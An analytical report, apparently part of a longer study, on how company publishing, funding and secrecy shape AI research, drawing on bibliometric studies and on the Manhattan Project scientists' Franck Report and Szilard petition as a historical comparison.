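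Abdalla and colleagues (2023) examined 78,187 publications on language processing and the CVs of 701 authors. They used fuzzy matching, which recognises a company's name despite small differences in spelling. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* reports their finding that the presence of large technology companies had driven the field's progress. Affiliations and CVs are good evidence of that presence but weaker evidence that the companies caused the progress, because companies also hire in fields that are already advancing quickly.

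### Who leads the joint papers

Joint papers make up most of industry's presence in the preprint data, so it matters who leads them. In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024) examined 20,549 papers from two leading conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, between 2010 and 2023. They took affiliations from the papers' PDFs because the usual databases miss many conference papers. They classified 1,919 papers, or 9%, as joint work between companies and universities.

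About 80% of the joint papers had a first author from a university, and in AI the first author is usually the person who wrote the paper. Yamauchi and Katsurai also trained a language model to distinguish the abstracts of joint papers from those of papers without company authors. On a test with equal numbers of both, the model was right 61% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The two groups therefore seem to cover similar subjects, although an abstract would not show whether a company had vetoed a topic or a result.

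The 9% is probably too low. Coakley and colleagues tested their own method on 400 hand-checked papers from the same two conferences, dating from 2013 to 2016. Of these, 58 (14.5%) were joint work, even though such papers were most common in later years. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) puts the rate of collaboration in AI at around 25%, close to the 26% among the 2025 preprints. If the software missed a similar proportion of joint papers every year, Yamauchi and Katsurai's data is more reliable for the trend in joint papers than for their share in any given year.

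### The peak around 2020

Industry's share of conference papers has fallen since Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson's series ended. Coakley and colleagues used a language model to classify 56,800 papers published at five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with a company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then declined notably. Yamauchi and Katsurai found that the share of joint papers peaked in 2020 or 2021 and was lower in 2022 and 2023. Both datasets include AAAI and IJCAI, so the findings are not fully independent.

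*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) instead counts papers that acknowledge company funding. Their share at top AI conferences fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. The 38% that Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson report for 2020 was therefore probably close to a peak, and extending their trend to 2026 would overestimate industry's share of conference papers.

Coakley and colleagues write that the number of industry papers has declined, but the chart they cite shows percentages, and industry's share can fall while its number of papers grows. The five conferences published 6,616 papers in 2021 and 12,026 in 2024, so the number of industry papers would have fallen only if industry's share had dropped by more than about 45%.

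Among preprints, company papers have multiplied. The table is calculated from Maganur and Kejriwal's yearly counts and leaves out papers with unknown affiliations.

| Year | Preprints with known affiliations | Company authors only | At least one company author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8,498 | 8.6% | 38.3% |
| 2022 | 10,366 | 7.9% | 38.7% |
| 2023 | 15,626 | 7.8% | 37.4% |
| 2024 | 23,341 | 8.1% | 35.6% |
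| 2025 | 28,370 | 9.1% | 35.4% |

The number of preprints with a company author tripled, from 3,257 in 2021 to 10,035 in 2025. Industry's share fell by about three percentage points, but the fall may be an artefact, because 37% of the 2025 preprints had unknown affiliations. Maganur and Kejriwal hand-checked 50 papers with unknown affiliations from each year. About 29% of the 2021 sample and 38% of the 2025 sample had a company author. If those proportions hold for all such papers, industry's share was about 35% in 2021 and 36% in 2025. This makes a real fall doubtful, though samples of 50 are too small to establish a rise.

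Companies are still writing more papers every year, but their share of papers at the leading conferences has shrunk. That share peaked before ChatGPT was released in late 2022, so neither the release nor the commercial race that followed can have started the decline. Rapid growth in academic submissions may have contributed to it.

The papers that companies publish are about as open as academic ones. Coakley and colleagues compared company and academic papers on seven items that help others repeat an experiment, such as code, data and details of the hardware. Across all the conferences and years, company papers did better in 200 comparisons and academic papers in 177, a difference that could be due to chance. Company papers have done better more often since 2018. The researchers suggest that the papers companies still submit may be essentially academic, and that companies have become more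 reluctant to publish the work closest to their products. If they are right, a study of published papers would show companies becoming more open even as they disclosed less about their most important work.

### The fall among the most-cited papers

The clearest decline is among the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year, which Stanford HAI identifies from OpenAlex. Industry had 19 papers on that list in 2022 and six in 2024, even as its share of notable models rose. "Industry" here must mean papers written only by companies, since Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers. The table combines figures from the 2025 and 2026 editions.

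| Year | Companies only | Companies with universities | Universities only | Google, alone or with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 17 | 31 | 34 | 15 |
| 2022 | 19 | 35 | 27 | 20 |
| 2023 | 7 | 25 | 42 | 8 |
| 2024 | 6 | – | – | 7 |

The 2024 figures are blank because of a printing error in the 2026 edition, which shows a chart of countries in place of the chart of sectors. Between 2022 and 2023, the number of most-cited papers written by companies alone fell by 63%. When papers written jointly with universities are included, the drop is smaller, at 41%, from 54 papers to 32.

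If nothing had changed, a difference as large as the one between 19 and seven out of 100 would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred.

Changes in the index's data cannot explain much of the fall either. Almost all of it happened between 2022 and 2023, and Stanford HAI published both years' figures in the same edition, using the same database. Only the step from seven to six depends on a comparison between editions. Missing affiliations, which distort the figures for all publications, hardly affect this list, because only two of the 300 papers from 2021 to 2023 had authors from an unknown sector.

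Citation lag is a more plausible objection, since recent papers have had less time to collect citations, and Stanford HAI warns that the lists can change. But Stanford HAI ranks each paper only against others from the same year, so lag would reduce industry's number only if company papers took longer than academic ones to attract citations. The reverse seems more likely, because a new model from a well-known company gets immediate attention. The 2026 edition still lists 17 company papers for 2021 and 19 for 2022. Either those lists have stopped changing or Stanford HAI has not fully recalculated them.

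The growth of the rest of the field explains a small part of the fall in companies' share of leading papers. AI publications increased by about 20% in 2023. If companies had produced as many leading papers as in 2022 and everyone else had produced 20% more, companies would still have contributed to about 50 of the top 100, rather than 32.

Two explanations remain, and they are hard to separate. Companies may have published less of their important research, or published it in places that OpenAlex covers poorly. Stanford HAI favours the first, writing that many industrial laboratories publish less often or disclose less detail in their papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* suggests that companies are moving from conferences to cheaper and quicker ways of publishing.

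Companies now often announce a model in a blog post or a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and risks. Such documents can count as publications. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, Meta's on Llama 2 and Google's on PaLM-E were among the most-cited papers of 2023. Databases more easily miss documents that exist only on a company's website, as Cottier and colleagues found with OpenAI. Some of industry's missing papers may therefore be publicly available, but none of these studies measures how many.

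### Reports of stricter rules at DeepMind

The best evidence that a laboratory has deliberately restricted publication concerns Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to The Next Web's summary of the report, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, intended to protect the company's lead. Fortune (2026) adds that some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI faced a six-month embargo.

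According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also said that the company had held back work in which Google's own models performed worse, as well as research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Commercial advantage alone does not easily explain withholding the research on OpenAI, since a company would normally gain from publicising a rival's faults. It might want to avoid a dispute or retaliation in kind.

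All three outlets rely on the same newspaper report, so they count as one piece of evidence. The scientists had first-hand knowledge, but the report relies on what they told a journalist, not on a published policy. Former employees may also have had other reasons to be unhappy with the company. The evidence shows that restrictions probably exist at one leading laboratory, but not how many papers the restrictions have stopped or whether other companies have similar rules.

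Most of the fall happened between 2022 and 2023, so DeepMind's rules could have caused it only if they were in force well before they were reported in 2025. Google's number did drop from 20 papers to eight between those years, which accounts for more than half of the fall in papers with company authors. But a six-month embargo only delays papers, and would move some from one year's list to the next. The number would stay lower only if the company blocked papers, or its researchers stopped writing them because they expected a refusal.

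Researchers who want to publish might respond by leaving. Fortune reports Zeki data showing that, of the people who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers think the tighter rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions for people who care about research. The figures only weakly support that idea, because at least 60% of the leavers joined competitors that also have commercial secrets to protect. Pay or a preference for a particular project could also explain the moves.

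### What outsiders lose

Companies probably do at least as much important AI research as before but publish less of it, which would explain why their share of highly cited papers has fallen. Their share of the leading models rose over the same period, which would be surprising if their research had become less important. They have also continued to hire researchers and buy computing power, and individual researchers publish less after moving from universities to companies.

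Outsiders used to learn much of what they knew about company models from published papers. The transformer and instruction tuning first appeared in papers that any academic could study, test and criticise. If a company keeps its next important method secret, academics may go on analysing an older design without realising that the leading models no longer use it. They could then warn about problems that developers have already fixed, or miss new ones.

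A six-month delay can do similar damage. The leading companies sometimes replace their best models within weeks, so a paper about a model's weaknesses may come out after most users have moved on to its successor. Outsiders can still learn from the paper, but it comes too late for them to warn people while the model is in wide use.

A company that publishes on its own website, as with a system card, also doesn't have to satisfy any outside reviewer. Conference reviewers can ask for missing evidence before they accept a paper. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* warns that a move away from conferences may also lead to fewer formal corrections and retractions.

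Publishing selectively does more harm than publishing less. Suppose a company runs ten studies of its model, and four of them find a serious weakness. If it publishes six at random, readers will on average see two or three of the bad results. If it instead withholds those four, readers will see none of them, though the number of papers is the same. The reported treatment of unfavourable results at DeepMind is therefore more worrying for independent warning than a general fall in output would be.

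Companies can have good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed paper might help someone build a dangerous system, attack an existing one, or copy expensive research. These reasons apply most strongly to training methods and to weaknesses that attackers could exploit immediately. They apply less to a finding that a model is unreliable or performs worse than its maker suggests, which users need to know. Counts of company papers combine both kinds of research. A company that withheld its training methods but published all its safety findings would have a lower count, but outsiders could still judge many of the risks.

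## Company funding of university research and its effect on what is studied

Companies also pay for research at universities, which an author's affiliation does not reveal. They can support academics in several ways, and each gives an academic something different to lose by criticising the company:

- A grant or research award pays for a project. A professor who hopes for another has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.
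- A fellowship pays a doctoral student or postdoc, who may later want a job at the company.
- Consulting pays the professor personally. About one in nine university AI researchers had a second job outside academia in 2017–21.
- A joint appointment makes the professor an employee of the company, usually with a duty to keep its secrets.
- Past employment no longer brings a salary, but a former employee may still own shares or have friends at the company.
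- Free computing time or model access costs the researcher nothing, but the company can withdraw it and stop the project.

A company has far more power over a professor who holds a joint post there than over one who interned there fifteen years ago. A figure that combines all such ties shows how many academics have had contact with companies, but not how many depend on them.

### Professors at four universities

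*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) looked for ties to industry among 267 computer science professors with tenured or tenure-track research posts at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. It searched their websites and CVs for links to 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. It recorded whether each professor had ever received a grant or award from one of these companies, had their studies funded by one, or worked for one, including as an intern or consultant.

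They counted a professor as working on AI ethics if he or she had published at least one paper on the subject between January 2015 and April 2020. The table gives each result as a share of the professors whose ties are known and as a share of the whole group.

| Group | Professors | Company grant, known cases | Company grant, whole group | Any tie, known cases | Any tie, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
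| All computer science | 267 | 52% | 29% | 84% | 47% |
| AI | 135 | 58% | 36% | 88% | 56% |
| AI ethics | 49 | 58% | 39% | 97% | 65% |

The two kinds of percentage differ so much because many professors publish little about their funding. Abdalla and Abdalla marked 118 of the 267 as "unknown" for grants and left them out of their main percentages. Of the 49 ethics researchers, 19 had received a company grant, 14 had not and 16 were unknown. The true share lies between 39%, if none of the 16 had a grant, and 71%, if all of them did. Professors like to list awards, so those with company money may be easier to classify, which would make the main figure of 58% too high. But Abdalla and Abdalla also treated every published CV as complete, so they may have missed some grants.

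The 97% figure counts even the weakest ties. Of 33 ethics researchers, 32 had at some time held a company grant, studied on company money or worked for a company, if only as an intern. Mohamed Abdalla discloses an internship at Google, so he would also be counted. Abdalla and Abdalla write that 58% of ethics faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money", but their data show only that these people had received some in the past, and do not include amounts or dates.

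Companies do not seem to have singled out ethics researchers for grants, since 58% of AI professors in general had also received one. Ties of any kind were reported for 97% of ethics researchers and 88% of AI professors in general, a difference of about three people. (The 88% comes from the totals in the study's table. The rows for Stanford and Berkeley repeat the numbers for ethics researchers, apparently by mistake.) All four universities are among the richest and best connected in the field, and Abdalla and Abdalla warn against applying the results to academics elsewhere.

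The study also found 17 commentaries on AI ethics in *Nature* and *Science*, ten of which (59%) had at least one author with a past or present tie to one of the companies. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* cites this as 59% of papers on ethics in "top AI journals", which suggests a much larger body of work. Between 2015 and 2019, all but one of the ethics workshops at the NeurIPS conference had an organiser who worked, or had recently worked, for one of the companies, and the exception featured the heads of AI at four large banks.

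Toronto's Vector Institute shows how hard it is to detect the effect of ties to industry. About a third of its money comes from industry, and its faculty has included a Google vice-president and the heads of AI at Uber and Nvidia. Abdalla and Abdalla say that the institute has been largely quiet about ethical problems its funders cause. They concede that the funding may not be the reason, though they think the risk of losing a third of a budget must have some effect. The institute would be just as quiet if it preferred technical work as it would if it feared its sponsors, so its silence doesn't reveal the cause.

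### The comparison with tobacco

The study's title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a covert effort by the tobacco company Philip Morris to recruit sympathetic scientists. In 1954, after research linked smoking to lung cancer, American tobacco companies placed a full-page statement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with those who protected public health. They also set up a research council to fund independent scientists. By 1986 the council claimed to have spent more than $130 million, which had led to nearly 2,600 papers.

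Most of that money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers often chose the projects, and they rejected proposals that treated smoking as dangerous or nicotine as addictive. They favoured research that might link lung cancer to other causes, such as keeping birds as pets. The companies then cited the funding in court as proof of their social responsibility.

Abdalla and Abdalla identify four purposes behind the tobacco money: improving the industry's image, influencing universities' decisions, steering which questions scientists studied, and finding academics who would speak for the industry. They look for parallels in technology companies' behaviour, such as the companies starting to fund work on ethical AI as public opinion turned against them in the late 2010s.

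The comparison holds best for grants. Academics who need money propose what they expect a funder to support, so a company can change what they study without asking anyone to suppress a result. Google used similar reasoning when it questioned the work of a group that had criticised it, because Google's competitor Oracle had given the group money.

The evidence of intent is much weaker for technology companies. Historians know why tobacco companies chose particular projects because court cases forced the companies to release internal documents. No such collection exists for AI, and Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that technology companies are trying to influence academia. The best document they cite is a leaked instruction from Google to its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in research on certain topics. It applied to Google's employees and, indirectly, to academics who wrote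 papers with them. The suggestion that companies vet university grants in the same way is a guess.

The harms and benefits of AI are also more varied and less certain than those of tobacco. Tobacco companies privately accepted that their product caused cancer while paying for research that cast doubt on the link. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and a company that funds research on fairness in AI may sincerely want the answer. The best test would be to compare the proposals a company accepts with those it rejects, but companies rarely publish the proposals they reject.

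Cutting financial ties with companies would also achieve less in AI than in tobacco research, where many public health researchers have done so. A scientist can buy cigarettes and study them without the manufacturer's help, but an AI researcher may need the developer's permission to see how a system works. A professor who refuses company money may therefore still depend on the company for access. A related problem is who funds the outside organisations that test AI systems.

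Abdalla and Abdalla propose that people who study the social effects of AI should be financially independent of its makers, perhaps in units separate from computer science departments. That would protect their freedom to speak but might leave them further from the people who understand the technology.

### Papers that acknowledge company money

Acknowledgements in papers show which research companies paid for, whereas CVs show only who has ever received company money. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (December 2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, about 10% of the papers acknowledged company funding and about 51% acknowledged public or nonprofit funding, while the rest named no funder.

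"Big Tech" in the title is too narrow, because the study counts any funder that is neither public nor nonprofit. A grant from a bank would qualify. One person classified the most common funders by hand, and software matched the rest against the names of known companies. The sample leaves out NeurIPS, which was missing from the database.

Acknowledgements also leave out a lot of company support. Authors sometimes forget to name a funder, and they may not mention free access to models, data or chips. Company researchers have even less reason to acknowledge funding, because their employer pays for their work through their salaries. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that 38% of leading conference papers in 2020 had a company author. If their conferences are comparable with the ones in this study, at least 27% of papers had a company author but no recorded company funding. Some of the papers the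 study calls "non-funded" must therefore be company research.

Papers with company funding have a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and ten for those with none. The study also reports that 12% of company-funded papers have a high citation impact, against 4% of those with other funding, but the way it calculates these percentages exaggerates the gap.

The 12% is the h-index of the company-funded papers, 570, divided by the number of those papers, 4,801. The h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each. For papers with other funding, the study divides an h-index of 893 by 25,190 papers. But the h-index grows more slowly than the number of papers, so a smaller group gets a higher percentage even if its papers are no better.

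Suppose the share of papers with at least *c* citations is *k*/*c*, where *k* is a constant. In a group of *N* papers, *h* then equals *Nk*/*h*, so *h* is the square root of *kN*. Under this assumption, a random sample of 4,801 papers with other funding would have an h-index of about 390, or 8% of the sample, so group size accounts for about half of the gap between 4% and 12%. Group size doesn't affect the medians in this way, and they suggest that company-funded papers get about twice as many citations.

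Funding is still a weak predictor of how often an individual paper will be cited. The study reports a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and states that this explains 13.3% of the variation, but the share explained is normally the square of the correlation, which is 1.8%. The citation advantage may also come from which researchers companies choose to fund, or from papers on widely used software and datasets, which attract many citations.

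The study measures insularity by taking the share of company-funded papers' citations that go to other company-funded papers, then subtracting the average share of citations that all three funding groups give to company-funded papers. The difference is about two percentage points. Because the average includes company-funded papers themselves, their share is about three points higher than the average for the other two groups.

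The title and abstract present this as a sign of greater insularity, but the results show that the other two groups favour their own kind by even more points. Neither comparison settles whether company-funded papers are more insular. A two-point preference is proportionally larger for a group with a tenth of the papers than for one with half of them, so company-funded papers could still be the most insular relative to their numbers. Some of the preference may also reflect subject matter, since people tend to cite work on their own subject and different funders support different subjects.

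Company-funded papers also cite slightly more recent work. They cite papers that are 4.79 years old on average, while papers with other funding cite papers that are 4.92 years old. This difference of about seven weeks is too small to show that companies make researchers neglect older ideas.

### Whether the money changes the research

When a company funds a professor of image recognition, it may have influenced the professor to take up the subject, or it may have selected the professor for already working on it. Selection can still change a field, because the professors companies choose can train more students and run larger experiments than their colleagues. But it does not mean that anyone has dropped an inconvenient question for money.

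Company grants may change what professors study, or they may go to professors who already study what companies want. Researchers could tell which by comparing what professors studied before and after a grant, or by comparing applicants who narrowly won one with those who narrowly missed. The studies most often cited by critics of industry make neither comparison. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* comes closest, because it compares papers by funding source. In company-funded papers, 77% of citations go to the ten most-cited fields, compared with 75% in papers with other funding and 72% in those with none. If company money narrows research, the effect on this measure is small.

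Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, found a clearer difference between companies' own research and everyone else's. They used software to sort AI preprints into several hundred topics and measured how varied the topics were. One measure depends only on how evenly papers are spread across topics. Another also depends on how different the topics are, so a laboratory studying photographs and medical law scores higher than one studying photographs and video. In repeated samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015, those with a company author were less varied on every measure.

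Companies concentrated on online recommendations, advertising, computer hardware and deep learning techniques. Papers without company authors were more likely to cover health care, medical scans, and the legal and ethical effects of AI. Adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model), a topic closely related to safety, were more common in company papers.

The difference is less certain when individual organisations are compared. Klinger and colleagues studied 188 companies, universities and other institutions, adjusting for how much each published. Companies' research appeared less varied in 15 of 18 estimates, but only five of the 18 were statistically significant. The estimates for individual organisations are also imprecise, but those estimated to have the narrowest research included MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford as well as Google and Microsoft.

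Three of those four universities are also in Abdalla and Abdalla's sample, where company ties were common. Company money may have narrowed their research, but they also train many of the people whom companies hire, and they may have specialised in deep learning before companies became interested. The study describes what each organisation published and does not test which explanation is right. For companies, it mainly shows that they choose to work on what they need.

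In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues examined what researchers say is good about their work. According to *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), they took 100 of the most-cited papers from two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read more than 3,500 sentences and noted which values each one promoted. Two people read 40% of the papers, and their agreement scored 0.61, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judgements were fairly consistent, but another team might have classified some sentences differently.

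The researchers also recorded authors' affiliations and funding, and found that the highly cited papers had increasingly close ties to technology companies and elite universities. This doesn't show that companies changed the values of the research. Company-funded papers attract more citations, so a sample of highly cited papers will include a larger share of them than the field as a whole. Academics with no company ties may also hold the same values, because reviewers and hiring committees reward those values. A later project, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), used abstracts from several areas of computer science, but left the link between values and funding for future work.

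If companies influence universities, the two sectors' research should become more alike. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*, from February 2026, found that it did, based on 17,783 papers from three language-processing conferences between 2000 and 2022. The researchers used software to identify the methods, datasets, tools and performance measures mentioned in each paper, then compared how often each item appeared in university and company papers. Their score depends on proportions instead of totals, so the two sectors would get the highest possible score if university papers mentioned one method 60 times and another 30 times, and company papers mentioned them 20 and 10 times.

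The similarity rose gradually and then much faster after 2018, when most researchers began to build on large pre-trained models such as Google's BERT. Some of the rise may come from the growing number of papers, because small samples can differ by chance even when the underlying research is the same. Researchers can also use the same tools to study different questions. A professor who looks for racial bias in BERT and an engineer who uses it to improve a search engine would both mention the model.

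The companies' strongest influence here may have come from publishing useful work rather than from grants. Academics adopted the transformer and BERT because they worked better than earlier methods. Academic work has also influenced companies, which replaced older translation systems with neural networks based on it. According to the study, the question of which sector dominates the other "remains unanswered".

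Together, these studies make it likely that companies and universities have moved towards the same methods, but they don't show that company grants caused it. This is partly because few professors publish all their funding and companies rarely disclose which researchers they turn down. Abdalla and Abdalla recommend that every researcher post complete funding information online, which would at least make before-and-after comparisons possible.

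### Who studies AI safety

Company laboratories publish a large share of the technical research on AI safety, although critics sometimes assume that they neglect it and leave it to universities. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent count by sector. It covers papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading US universities. It splits credit for each paper among institutions according to their share of its authors.

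| | Six universities | Five companies | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 | 30% |
| Safety and reliability papers | 438 | 255 | 37% |
| Safety papers as a share of output | 12% | 17% | – |

The companies therefore devoted more of their published research to safety than the universities did. (One of the study's tables gives smaller totals for "all" papers, but the numbers add up only if that row excludes the safety papers.) Google DeepMind published more safety papers than any of the six universities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety work than any of those universities did.

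Industry's share of all safety research is probably lower than 37%, because the sample includes the most active companies but only six of the world's universities and no nonprofit laboratories. The study also counts all research posts on Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, while it takes university work from a database of papers. However, it misses some important company work, including an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions that has about 13,000 citations. The study used keywords and a language model to identify safety papers, under a broad definition that includes tests of a model's general performance.

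Companies and universities also study different parts of safety. Company papers focus increasingly on alignment (making a model behave as its developers and users intend) and on testing models, mostly before release. Universities do most of the work on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect the risks that appear once people use a model. Their evidence is that only 4% of company papers mention a set of high-risk subjects, but the figure for university papers is only slightly higher, at 6%.

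Some of the differences are clearer after adjusting for each sector's total output. The next table gives the number of papers on each subject per 1,000 generative AI papers, calculated from the study's counts.

| Subject | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Factual and coding errors | 8 | 16 |
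| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 4 | 4 |
| Audits and disclosure | 4 | 5 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4 | 3 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Companies devote a much smaller share of their papers than universities do to medicine and misinformation, but twice the share to errors. Both sectors publish very little on persuasion, audits and copyright. These figures come from searches for words in titles and abstracts, and many of the papers found are not about safety. For example, only 26% of the medical papers also counted as safety research. Several rows include fewer than ten company papers, so small differences are not meaningful.

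Commercial interest could explain why companies published so little on persuasion. A model that makes fewer mistakes sells better, while a paper showing that the model manipulates its users could help someone sue. Universities have no such product to protect, yet they published just as little on the subject. They may lack the data, since only the developer can see how millions of people use its model.

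Strauss and colleagues also blame an intellectual movement concerned with existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could destroy humanity. They argue that the movement turned attention from current harms to the model itself, first at companies and later at universities. If so, the companies' interest in alignment comes partly from what their researchers believe. People who worry about advanced AI may choose to work at the companies building it, which would be another selection effect. Someone who considers existential risk the most serious danger would see the focus on alignment as a good use of the companies' researchers rather than as neglect.

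These counts also miss any research that companies do not publish. Strauss and colleagues found signs that several institutions published fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind. Paper counts also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, so gaps in the data may explain some of the decline.

The companies' strength in alignment research makes outside criticism harder in one respect, because academics who want to judge whether an alignment method works often have to start from papers by the company that invented it. Outsiders still have more to check than if the company had published nothing. On medical use and misinformation, universities already publish more than the companies, so outside experts have a stronger base of their own research to draw on when they warn of problems.

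## How the atomic scientists were able to warn

The scientists who built the atomic bomb are the best-known example of experts who warned the public about their own work. In the autumn of 1945 they went to Washington, explained nuclear weapons to Congress and helped defeat a bill the War Department had drafted. They had the technical knowledge and access to the facts that such a warning requires, but until the war ended they lacked the freedom to speak and an income that did not come from the Army.

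### The Franck Report

The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago was part of the Manhattan Project, the secret US programme that built the atomic bomb. In a 2023 essay for the *Atlantic*, republished by Portside, John Mark Hansen points out that the scientists who remained at Chicago had time to think about how governments would use nuclear technology. The laboratory's director let the Nobel-winning physicist James Franck organise a study of the subject, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). Franck's six co-authors included Leo Szilard, who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction, and Glenn Seaborg, a co-discoverer of plutonium.

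In *The Franck Report* (1945), dated 11 June, Franck, Hughes and colleagues advised the US government against an unannounced atomic attack on Japan. They argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the bomb, because foreign scientists already knew the basic physics and the Soviet Union probably had uranium. Once the world knew about the bomb, other countries would race to build their own. Only an international agreement could prevent this, and a surprise attack would destroy the trust that an agreement required. They therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb to foreign representatives in a desert or on a barren island. If an agreement looked unlikely, they thought even a demonstration might be a mistake, because it would start the race sooner.

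The scientists expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

Franck and colleagues called themselves "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" that the rest of mankind did not know about, but they could not tell the public. Their typescript, in six numbered copies, carried a warning that the Espionage Act prohibited showing it to unauthorised people. Military censors inked out a sentence and reduced the bomb's claimed destructiveness from a million times that of a rocket bomb to a thousand times. The public could not read the report until 1 May 1946, when the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed a declassified version, as Kutchesfahani (2020) notes in *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan*.

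The government also received advice from a panel of four senior project scientists, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence, which reported on 16 June. The Science Panel (1945) recommended telling Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon in advance, but saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Its members reached the opposite conclusion to Franck's committee, although they had the same employer and at least as much information.

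### Szilard's petition

In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) then asked Harry Truman not to use the bomb unless the Allies had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Seventy people at the Chicago laboratory signed the final version, dated 17 July. They included the physicist Eugene Wigner and the head of the biology division, but 22 had titles such as junior chemist, research assistant or technician. Szilard and J. J. Nickson were the only members of Franck's committee who signed.

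More people signed other versions. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Gest reported finding the names of about 152 signers in the National Archives, including at least 67 at the project's site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where Gest had also signed. At Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, Oppenheimer persuaded Edward Teller not to circulate the petition.

Szilard's colleagues pressed him to send the petition through official channels. He handed it over on 19 July. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, chose a roundabout route, and it reached the office of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, on 1 August. Truman was still in Europe, and Stimson's assistant put it in a secret file. The United States bombed Hiroshima five days later. When Szilard tried to publish the petition after the war, Groves had it classified again, and the government kept it secret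 until 1958. Gest regrets that Truman never saw it but doubts that it would have changed the decision.

The Army also made the scientists look more united behind its plans than they were. In a poll at Chicago, 15% favoured whatever use would end the war fastest with the fewest American losses, and 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan, followed by a new chance to surrender before full use. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy for the project's sites, added the two groups together and reported that most supported the plans. But 72%, including the same 46%, wanted a demonstration in either Japan or the United States and then a chance to surrender.

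Szilard underestimated the risk of signing in his covering letter of 4 July. He told colleagues that Germans who protested against their government had risked life and liberty, while the signers risked only the displeasure of their superiors. On the same day, Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser to ask about a 1943 meeting with Szilard. As *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945* explains, Groves could have brought charges under the Espionage Act if Szilard had revealed secrets there, but he found nothing he could use. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", probably to help punish them. According to the Nuclear Museum, few signers were able to keep working on weapons after the war, though some may not have wanted to.

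### From the laboratories to Congress

The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the weapon's existence, but the scientists were still not free to discuss it. After the fighting with Japan stopped, Nichols wrote to Szilard that the Espionage Act still applied and that people connected with the project could reveal only what official statements already contained. Drueding (2004) writes in *The Natural Business of a Scientist* that scientists at the main laboratories formed associations, but that these stayed publicly quiet for two months at the War Department's request.

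Drueding's undergraduate thesis relies heavily on Alice Kimball Smith's *A peril and a hope* (1965), the standard history of the movement. Smith knew many of the people involved and had been assistant editor of the *Bulletin*, according to the Nuclear Museum. Drueding values the book's detail but finds it too uncritical of the scientists.

The scientists broke their silence over a bill that Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced on 3 October 1945. It would have put atomic energy under a powerful part-time commission. By Drueding's account, military officers could have filled the commission's two full-time posts, and anyone who broke its security rules would have risked ten years in prison. The House committee planned a single day of hearings, with testimony from Groves and other supporters. After the scientists protested, it added a second day, on which Szilard testified.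 Time's *The Atomic Age* reported that some scientists were angry enough to talk of breaking the Army's security rules.

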